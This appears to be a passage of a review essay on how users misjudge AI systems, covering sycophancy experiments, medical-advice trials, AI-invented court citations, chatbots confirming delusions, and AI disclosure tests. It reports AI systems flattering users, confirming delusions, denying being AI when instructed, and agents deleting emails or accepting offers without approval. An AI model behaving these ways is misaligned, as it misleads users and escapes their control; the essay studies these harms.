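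The resulting sycophancy is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models approved of the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

A developer can change this behaviour considerably without retraining the model. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of standing instructions and ran it through several tests:

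| Instructions | Accepted the user's framing | Told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault | Final answer right after repeated challenges | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 20.3% | 19.4% | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| None | 50.5% | 24.6% | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 58.8% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 71.6% | 62.7% | 8.7% | 53.6% |

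The model's general knowledge hardly changed, so a user who asked neutral questions would see no difference between the versions, but one who expressed an opinion would. About a fifth of the time, the model told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault, even when it was instructed to put accuracy first.

### What sycophancy makes people believe

Sycophancy can make a chatbot seem impartial. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people talked to chatbots, mostly about political subjects such as gun control. People saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. The agreeable chatbots also made people's opinions more extreme and more certain.

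*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation by having some chatbots supply facts while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. Removing the validation might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but leave most of its influence on opinions intact.

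Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why selected facts could mislead even a perfectly rational user. She starts with some data d₀ and forms a hypothesis h, then asks a chatbot for another example, d₁. By Bayes' rule, her new belief is:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

This works if the chatbot draws its examples from the real world. If it picks examples that fit her hypothesis, each one makes her more confident without bringing her closer to the truth. Her reasoning is sound, but she wrongly believes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

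Suppose the user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks the hidden rule is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" or "any three even numbers". If the numbers go up to 20, eight sequences fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second. The chatbot then offers 8-10-12. If sequences are chosen at random, the chance of getting that one is 1 in 8 under the first rule and 1 in 1,000 under the second, so it is 125 times as likely under the first. Her confidence in the first rule rises from 50% to 125 ÷ 126, or about 99%. If the second rule is true, a random sequence that fits it would almost certainly have ruled out the first.

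Batista and Griffiths ran an experiment like this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and said how sure they were. The chatbot then gave them two more sequences, and they guessed again after each one.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the true rule | 29.5% |
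| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No instruction | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot raised participants' confidence about as much as the one told to confirm their guesses, and was no better at helping them find the rule. Telling the chatbot to praise participants didn't lower their success, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that which facts a chatbot presents matters more than whether it flatters. The test may exaggerate the problem because participants could not choose what the chatbot showed them, whereas ordinary users can ask for a counterexample.

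People may not notice sycophancy while they are busy with a task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of which tended to go along with their mistakes. Most did not notice the sycophancy. Before and after using each chatbot, they rated 12 statements about the faults from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The sycophantic chatbot left them with less accurate beliefs when confidence was taken into account, but made no clear difference to how many statements they judged correctly. It seems to have strengthened wrong beliefs more than it created new ones.

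In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), by contrast, people who were asked to rate chatbots easily told very sycophantic ones from less sycophantic ones, and their ratings of the two differed by 2.32 standard deviations. People can evidently recognise sycophancy when a questionnaire directs their attention to it, but a student with ten minutes to fix a program is thinking about the program and may not notice it.

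### Evidence that agreeable chatbots can still help

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Everyone first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, while others decided without one. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer.

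Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. Its arguments were one-sided, but they probably still included enough points people hadn't considered to reduce polarisation. A more sycophantic version lost this benefit, but it did not make choices more polarised than having no chatbot.

These findings are compatible with the others because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, those who got approval rated themselves about a point more in the right than those who got disapproval. The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot, so disapproval may account for some of the gap by making people doubt themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann also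 point out that in Rathje and colleagues' study, standard chatbots with no instructions to flatter or challenge did not affect political attitudes.

A chatbot can also improve people's decisions while leading them to think, wrongly, that it is impartial. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, so their results do not show whether people realised the chatbot was favouring their side.

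### How much depends on the user

Some differences between groups of users are larger than the effects of changing the chatbot. In a separate survey of 1,100 people, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated GPT-4o's human-likeness at an average of 3.98 out of 5. In the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, the average was 3.29. The 0.69-point gap is nearly twice the 0.39 points that the most human-like design added in the experiment. However, people in some countries may give higher ratings on questionnaires regardless of the question.

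Ratings of human-likeness rose with age until roughly 50 and then fell. They did not differ significantly between men and women, or between people who had used AI a lot and people who had used it little.

With sycophancy, the system's behaviour seems to matter more than the user's traits. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval from the AI raised people's sense of being in the right by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale. A positive attitude to AI increased that effect by 0.30, though this figure depends on how the researchers scaled attitudes. In another experiment, seeing the adviser as objective increased the effect by 0.72. Personality and demographics made little difference. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, frequent users of AI were no more vulnerable than other people, and the chatbot made their choices converge more than other people's.

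The evidence on other user factors is harder to compare. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy thinking hard are less likely to accept wrong answers, but self-rated expertise made little difference in Jones and colleagues' experiments. In their paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who lack time or mental energy may accept an answer without checking it, even if they are not especially trusting. This would affect behaviour more than belief, so giving people more time might help more than correcting their view of the system. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues list lonely people, children and older adults as groups that still need study.

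### Disclaimers and reminders

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to change their opinion of the advice more than its influence on them. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people identical replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People who were told that an AI wrote the replies trusted them less, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for moral integrity. But sycophantic replies were just as effective at convincing them that they were in the right, so a company that measured only trust would overestimate the label's effect.

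People can know that a chatbot is an AI and still credit it with human qualities. Everyone in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' survey knew they were talking to a chatbot, and 75% still rated it as conscious. That figure may be largely a result of the questionnaire. When the researchers asked people to say in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation. Reminding users that the chatbot isn't conscious may therefore address something few of them were thinking about.

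General warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes can lead users to reject correct answers. Suppose a system answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, and a warning makes a user reject one answer in five. If she can't tell good answers from bad ones, she will reject about 18 right answers along with two wrong ones. That might be worthwhile for drug doses but not for recipe ideas. A warning about a specific weakness, such as counting objects in pictures, would lead her to reject fewer right answers.

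### Less human-like or less agreeable products

Less human-like wording makes a chatbot seem less human, but it may not correct users' more dangerous mistakes. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, the plainest version seemed just as intelligent and conscious as the others. Cheng and colleagues also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones, and found no difference in how strongly sycophancy affected people's view of a quarrel. They conclude that changing the style is unlikely to solve the problem.

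A company could still lose business by using plainer wording, because people chatted less with the plainest version. After the earlier survey, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer an even more human-like AI.

Reducing sycophancy addresses the problem more directly, but users may not like the result. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated the version that put accuracy first 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. They also trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26), although it had kept to correct answers much better in the earlier tests.

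That version also lowered people's confidence in their own opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the version without instructions. These questions have no agreed answer, so people may have found good reasons for doubt, or the chatbot's persistence may have worn them down. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the final emails were of about the same quality for all four versions.

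Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both how often the chatbot disagreed and how it sounded, so the low ratings don't prove that people dislike accuracy. People may have objected mainly to the chatbot's tone, in which case a developer could keep the disagreement and make the tone kinder.

Making a chatbot even more agreeable does not seem to win more approval. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions did no better than the version without instructions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, extra sycophancy made users find the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and slightly reduced demand for it. Companies may already be close to the level of agreeableness that users like best. If so, they have little reason to increase it but would lose approval by reducing it.

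Users can also choose sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. At least some people therefore seem to know that choosing an agreeable chatbot means giving up some objectivity. Others, like Rathje and colleagues' participants, may think the agreeable chatbot is also the unbiased one.

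### Friction, visible sources and teaching

Adding friction means making people do something before they can use an answer, such as confirming a step or giving their own view first. Ibrahim and colleagues' overreliance paper cites research showing that friction changes how much people rely on a system. But a person who has to click "I have checked this" may click it without checking anything. Friction can also change behaviour without changing belief, though changing behaviour may be enough when the aim is to stop an agent from deleting emails.

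Making people correct a system's errors can lead them to underestimate it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, showed people a program that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some participants only marked each result right or wrong, while others also had to move the boxes to the correct place. Those who moved the boxes thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less, although its accuracy was constant. It made no clear difference whether the researchers had led participants to believe that the program was learning from their feedback.

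Correcting a box by hand may make an error more memorable than ticking "wrong" does. The effect disappeared in a more subjective task, in which people adjusted the list of words a program used to identify a text's topic. All groups in that task thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed the same. Asking users to fix mistakes could therefore make them underrate one product and overrate another.

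Visible sources let people check an answer, but they can also make it more persuasive to people who don't. Copilot users studied by Seymour and colleagues trusted answers with citations and felt no need to open the citations. Bhat and Long cite earlier work in which explanations of a system's decisions increased trust even when the explanations were nonsensical. To test whether sources help, a researcher would need to plant some citations that do not support the answer and see whether people reject those answers more often than sound ones.

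AI literacy teaching is a common proposal, but it has less evidence behind it. Cheng and colleagues suggest teaching people about sycophancy in advance, as some programmes do with misinformation, and Bhat and Long want chatbots to explain what they are. Neither paper tests whether this works. General knowledge may not be enough, since Summer Yue and Matt Robb both worked with technology and still misjudged what their agents would do.

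Lessons might work better if they taught a specific task. For example, a teacher could have students describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side and compare the replies. To test the lesson fairly, researchers would assign students at random to take it or not, then give both groups a new chatbot some weeks later. They would measure whether the students who took the lesson reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

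## What harm mistaken beliefs have caused

Lessons, friction and plainer wording all have drawbacks, so it matters how much harm mistaken beliefs do. A harm counts here only if a false belief about the deployed system helped cause it. Suppose a man takes too much of a painkiller because a chatbot recommended the dose. His belief helped cause the harm if he thought chatbots were almost never wrong about doses and would otherwise have asked a pharmacist. If he knew the answer might well be wrong but was in pain and no pharmacy was open, the chatbot's error hurt him without any misperception on his part. This test excludes much of the harm AI systems do. It is also hard to apply, because most records describe what people did but not what they believed.

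### Judging symptoms with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios between August and October 2024. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do on a five-step scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right step for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

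When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right step less than 44.2% of the time. People without a model chose the right step about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Nobody in the trial was ill, so it is evidence of poor judgments, not injuries.

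The transcripts show roughly where the 60-point gap in naming conditions arose. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, so about 26 points of the gap arose because the model didn't mention one. At least 34 more arose because people left the right suggestion out of their final answers.

Poor questions and poor answers both contributed to the early loss. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. The one who said the headache had come on suddenly got the correct advice to seek emergency care. GPT-4o told the other to lie down in a dark room, which was bad advice even without that detail.

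Some users may leave out medical information because they are used to doctors asking for what they need and wrongly expect a chatbot to question them as thoroughly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the doctor's questions matched the final one in 66 cases. A user who leaves out a sudden onset because she doesn't know it matters lacks medical knowledge but hasn't misjudged the chatbot. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations, also found that users leave out context and ask leading questions, but their reasons are rarely clear from chat logs.

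Too much trust cannot explain the later loss. The researchers did not penalise wrong answers, so a participant who trusted the model completely and listed everything it suggested would have scored about 69%, twice what participants achieved. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Participants may have distrusted the right suggestion, forgotten it or not understood why it mattered.

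There are a few direct signs of overestimation. Two participants seem to have relied on how confident the AI sounded. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the comparison group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions. They could not have known this because they had received no feedback. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave several chatbots' medical answers similar ratings, while five doctors saw clear differences. The study is very small, but it fits the evidence that people struggle to tell good answers from bad ones.

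Poor communication therefore seems to explain most of the gap in Bean and colleagues' trial, and misperception a smaller part. The researchers did not measure misperception, which would have required asking people what they expected the chatbot to do.

The three models are now old, and newer products may ask better questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions that led people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. People who used the structured versions more often said they felt prepared, and clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive. But people can feel prepared and still misjudge their symptoms. Newer products also make serious mistakes. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to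 48 hours for care in more than half of the emergencies. If a patient came to harm by waiting, the product's error would be the main cause, though a more accurate view of its reliability might have prevented the harm.

### Invented citations and other professional errors

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about material that generative AI made up, usually citations of cases that do not exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, with 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the list leaves out filings that nobody checked. Part of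 the increase could come from judges checking more carefully.

These are counts of bad filings, and only some of the people responsible had misjudged the AI. A Louisiana lawyer clearly had misjudged it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he had Claude write a brief and that a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. According to the court's order, the lawyer had believed the output was accurate.

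Like Matthew Reeves, who knew that ChatGPT makes things up, one New York lawyer may have been reckless more than mistaken. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited in one brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He may have believed then that AI review would catch invented cases, but he filed more false citations after the court warned him, and the judge found that he had acted in bad faith.

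People without lawyers are probably more likely to believe a citation is real, since they have less training and fewer ways to check. Of 50 decisions on Charlotin's list from 22 April to 6 May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate Canadian database had 284 decisions by 4 November, and that 83% of those examined concerned people representing themselves. The chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court said these people's documents had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which courts must check one by one.

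Lawyers who know not to trust ChatGPT may still wrongly assume that a specialist legal tool can only cite real cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research finding that legal tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Three of the 50 decisions name specialist legal products, two from LexisNexis and one called CoCounsel, although the database does not show that these lawyers made this assumption.

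The resulting harm often falls on people who never used the AI. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order, which a law clerk had used generative AI in drafting, that cited an invented decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people. In October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge from the case and vacated the injunction, so the parties have to reargue part of the case.

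There is much less evidence about other professions. In their overreliance paper, Ibrahim and colleagues mention doctors who follow a wrong AI diagnosis and programmers who release insecure AI-written code, but they don't count such cases. The long list of legal cases doesn't show that lawyers make more of these errors than doctors or programmers do, because courts publish their decisions, while hospitals and software companies seldom publish their mistakes.

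### Delusional beliefs in long conversations

Alex Taylor thought he had reached a conscious entity inside OpenAI's software, which is a belief about the system itself. Allan Brooks's belief that he had made a mathematical discovery was about mathematics, so his case counts as a misunderstanding of AI only if he also misjudged ChatGPT, for example by treating its praise as an expert's verdict.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using language models to group and summarise them so that nobody had to read private messages. In one group, Claude repeatedly confirmed stories of persecution and accepted technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. Users asked questions such as "am I crazy?" and took each confirmation as further proof. In another group, Claude agreed that users were prophets or divine beings.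 These users seem not to have realised that a chatbot's agreement is no evidence for a story if it would have agreed whether or not the story was true.

Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 instances in which people acted on their mistaken beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. The consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and isolation. Most of the people continued to hold their beliefs. Some of the beliefs, much like Taylor's, concerned AI consciousness and abuse by companies.

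It is hard to say how common this is. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. That figure includes conspiracy theories, mistaken ideas about other people's feelings, and beliefs that a psychiatrist might call delusional, and nobody diagnosed the users. Clinical reports can identify illness, and Sharma and colleagues cite work by Østergaard and colleagues that links long conversations with delusions and later harm. But case reports cannot give a rate, because they do not show how many similar people used chatbots without trouble.

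Prior illness makes the cause harder to establish. Futurism reports that extreme cases, some linked to suicides and a murder, especially involve people with existing conditions. Many of these people would have become ill anyway. If three people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, and chatbots have no effect on this, a product with 100 million users would still have 30,000 users who had a first episode that year, and many would have talked to it about their fears. A delusion about a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it, since people have long had delusions about radios and televisions.

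A chatbot could still make an existing illness worse. Sharma and colleagues found that most groups of conversations in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality became more extreme as they went on. Experiments on sycophancy show that one-sided answers can make even healthy people more certain. To find out how much a chatbot worsens an illness, researchers could compare patients with similar histories who did and did not use one, or check whether hospital admissions changed after a company made its chatbot less agreeable.

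The test assumes that a correct belief about the system would have prevented some of the harm, but a person in a psychotic state may be unable to accept a correction. A belief that the chatbot is alive could then be a symptom of the illness rather than a cause of it.

### How often ordinary use carries a risk

Sharma and colleagues' main results concern conversations that could do harm, whether or not they did. The data come from 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website over one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for three kinds of risk. These were that a conversation could distort the user's view of reality, replace the user's own moral judgment, or lead to actions that did not fit the user's values. It also rated four conditions that might increase the danger. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

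| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted view of reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted moral judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted action | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User treats the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| User is attached to the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
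| User depends on the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| User is vulnerable | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

For the first row, "mild" could mean that Claude left a wrong statistic uncorrected, while "severe" meant that it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. At the severe rate, a product with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

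The counts for the rare categories are the least certain, because even a small error rate can make many of the counted cases wrong. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted reality to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about two-thirds of its severe ratings in that category would be wrong. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a program that rated everything "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation except the severe ones. On the other hand, Sharma and colleagues think they probably missed much of the harm, because people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot.

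Few of these ratings measure beliefs about Claude. The closest is the rating for treating Claude as an authority. Conversations that scored higher on it also more often contained signs of actual harm, but the same model made both judgments from the same text, which could have created some of the link. In addition, some users who called Claude "Master" were role-playing.

Some users asked whether their partner loved them, and Claude gave confident verdicts on people it knew only from one side of a quarrel. Anyone who relied on such a verdict had probably overestimated what Claude could work out from their account. In other conversations, users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". About one conversation in 5,600 contained signs of a regretted or ill-fitting action of this general kind. These users may have been right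 about Claude's ability to write a persuasive message and wrong only about how they would feel after sending it. If so, the harm didn't come from a mistaken belief about Claude.

User complaints would not reveal the worst cases. Anthropic reports that people who appeared to act on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, while those who showed signs of regretting an action gave lower ratings.

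### Counting reported incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Three language models classified whether each entry involved overreliance, based on its title and description. All three classified 147 entries (11%) as involving overreliance.

The labels are not very accurate. One of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand, half of which the models had supposedly labelled as overreliance. The published results are puzzling, because they put the models' share of positive labels in this sample at 37% when it should have been 50%. At face value, they mean that the researcher agreed with 26 of the models' 37 positive labels and found another 11 cases among the 63 entries that the models had rejected. If the same rates held for the whole database, the number of overreliance cases would be:

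147 × (26 ÷ 37) + 1,192 × (11 ÷ 63) ≈ 103 + 208 = 311

The true figure could therefore be about twice the published one. Ibrahim and colleagues present their count only as a description of trends and say that stronger claims would need more checking.

Even if every label were correct, the database would not show how often mistaken beliefs do harm. It contains only incidents that people noticed and reported, so it has no record of how many people used AI without incident. The labels also cover every kind of AI since 2015, and they include cases where an organisation failed to supervise a system. Those cases may not involve a mistaken belief, since a manager who removes human checks to save money may know how unreliable the system is.

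### Harm from underestimating AI

Harm from underestimating AI systems is recorded less often, since nobody reports an incident about a question they never asked. Bean and colleagues' trial may contain some examples, because people often left out a correct suggestion that the model had given them. If they did so because they thought the model was unreliable, underestimating it made them miss the right answer. But the comparison group did better without any model, so people who avoided these chatbots altogether lost nothing on average, since even a capable model doesn't help people who can't get good advice from it.

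The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. This reluctance isn't necessarily a mistake, since the doctor may be more reliable. The studies also mostly measured people's stated intentions rather than their behavior.

Underestimating what an AI system can do also leaves people unprepared for it. A programmer who assumes that a coding agent cannot read his private files has no reason to move them somewhere safer. Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her emails, and Matt Robb, whose agent accepted an offer, could each have prevented the harm by limiting the agent's access if they had known that it would not wait for approval.

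Victims of voice-cloning scams may make a similar mistake if they think no machine could imitate their daughter's voice. Ibrahim and colleagues told their models not to count such scams as overreliance. The victims also fall outside the definition of misperception because they don't use the system, but underestimating AI also harms many people who haven't chosen to use it.

The table compares these harms. The evidence that a harm occurred is often much stronger than the evidence that a false belief helped cause it.

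| Harm | Belief involved | Strength of the evidence | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging symptoms | The chatbot will ask for whatever it needs, or is right when it sounds sure | Strong for poor results in a trial with older models; weak for the role of belief | Unknown, but many people ask chatbots about their health |
| Invented citations in court | The citations are real, or the AI can check its own work | Strong for the harm; good for belief in a few cases | At least 2,184 decisions by October 2026, an unknown share of them due to false belief |
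| Acting on delusions | The chatbot is a conscious being, or its agreement is proof | Moderate for chatbots reinforcing delusions; weak for causing them | Rare per conversation, but possibly many people worldwide |
| Regretted messages and damaged relationships | The chatbot can judge people from one side of the story | Moderate for the harm; weak for the role of belief | Signs in about 1 in 5,600 Claude conversations |
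| Agents acting without approval | The agent will wait or ask first | Strong in individual cases | Unknown, and likely to grow as more people use agents |
| Correct advice ignored | The system's answer is not worth following | Weak outside the laboratory | Possibly common, with mostly small losses |
| Private data exposed | The system cannot reach the data | Weak; mainly illustrative examples | Unknown |

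## Whether user misperception belongs in AI safety research

Even where mistaken beliefs have clearly hurt people, it doesn't follow that AI safety researchers should study them. Product designers or teachers might be better placed to deal with them. The argument for including them in safety research has four premises:

1. Users' mistakes about AI systems are systematic, not random.
2. The mistakes contribute to serious or widespread harm.
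3. They depend on properties of the system that developers choose.
4. Tests of a model's behaviour alone miss them.

If all four premises are true, researchers who look only at the model will overlook a harm that developers could reduce. The argument also assumes that preventing this kind of harm is part of a safety researcher's job. Someone could accept all four premises and still think that product designers should do this work, or that more urgent dangers should come first.

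Ibrahim and colleagues, whose group includes researchers at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, make the bolder claim that measuring and reducing overreliance must become central to research on LLMs and to how companies deploy them. Their claim is about behaviour, so some of the evidence for it doesn't concern users' false beliefs.

### Whether the mistakes follow a pattern

Many of users' mistakes are predictable, which gives developers a better chance of correcting them than if they were random. People trust longer explanations more, although the extra words don't help them spot errors, and Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to predict which answers would change people's minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI's risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI's suggestions. They were less likely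 to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of effort is weak evidence about what people believed, but the effect of attitude suggests that some people accepted errors because they expected the AI to be right.

Users' mistakes about AI can be systematic even though they go in both directions. People overrated language models on hard exam questions but underrated an AI that guessed ages from photographs. If such mistakes vary predictably with the task, they can be corrected for. Remedies are still harder to design, since a general warning would help people who trust a system too much and hurt those who trust it too little.

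### Whether the harm is serious enough

The evidence of harm is uneven, as the invented court citations and the cases of delusion show. Figures from OpenAI give an idea of how many people could be at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the company's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15%, or about a million people, may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Neither figure shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone. The report finds no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem, and people who are already vulnerable tend to use them more.

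Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the known cases of harm are often isolated. But they argue that evidence is scarce partly because researchers lack good ways to measure overreliance in conversations, and that waiting for proof would be unwise because some harms, such as loss of skills, build up slowly.

The lack of measurement explains why the evidence is thin, but it doesn't show that the harm is large, because the evidence would be thin whether the harm was common or rare. This supports measuring more, but it does little to justify making every chatbot slower or less pleasant to use.

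The argument against waiting has better support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before mainstream journalists reported on the problem. Researchers could have had an early warning, with little effort, by tracking such posts.

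There is also some evidence that people lose skills when they use AI. In a clinical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within three months of getting AI support. Ibrahim and colleagues note that losing speed at mental arithmetic does little harm because calculators are very reliable, whereas LLMs are less reliable and people use them for a much wider range of thinking. A doctor could lose skills without having any false beliefs about the AI, but if she wrongly believes that it can replace her judgment, she will see less reason to keep practising.

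### What developers can change

The best evidence that developers influence users' beliefs comes from experiments that changed only the chatbot. For example, replies that approved of people's behaviour made them surer that they were in the right. Developers can also affect whether people know they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, examined whether 23 models disclose that they are AI when people try to find out. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 13% of interactions and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%. Adding "Never say you are AI" to the models' instructions reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27%.

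RealityTest records the models' answers but doesn't measure what people concluded from them. Still, a customer who asks whether she is talking to a person is more likely to end up with a false belief if the model answers falsely.

Users also influence the answers they get. The wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in disclosure, while the choice of model explained only 10% to 18%. Developers could reduce the effect of wording, which is large partly because they have not trained their models to disclose reliably however people ask. The smaller figure for models therefore doesn't show that developers matter less than users.

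Some influences are harder for developers to change, such as beliefs people bring from news stories and older products, or instructions added by businesses that build on a model. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore divide the causes of overreliance among the model, the design of the product around it, and the user. In their account, the model's manner mainly affects how likely people think it is to be right, while users' traits affect how likely they think they would be to get the answer right themselves. Developers have more control over the first judgment, which is enough for the argument even if they are not the only cause.

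### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong, and users act on every wrong answer they don't notice. Model A's mistakes are easy to see, such as code that won't run or a date in the wrong century, while Model B's are plausible.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a test of the model alone | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 |
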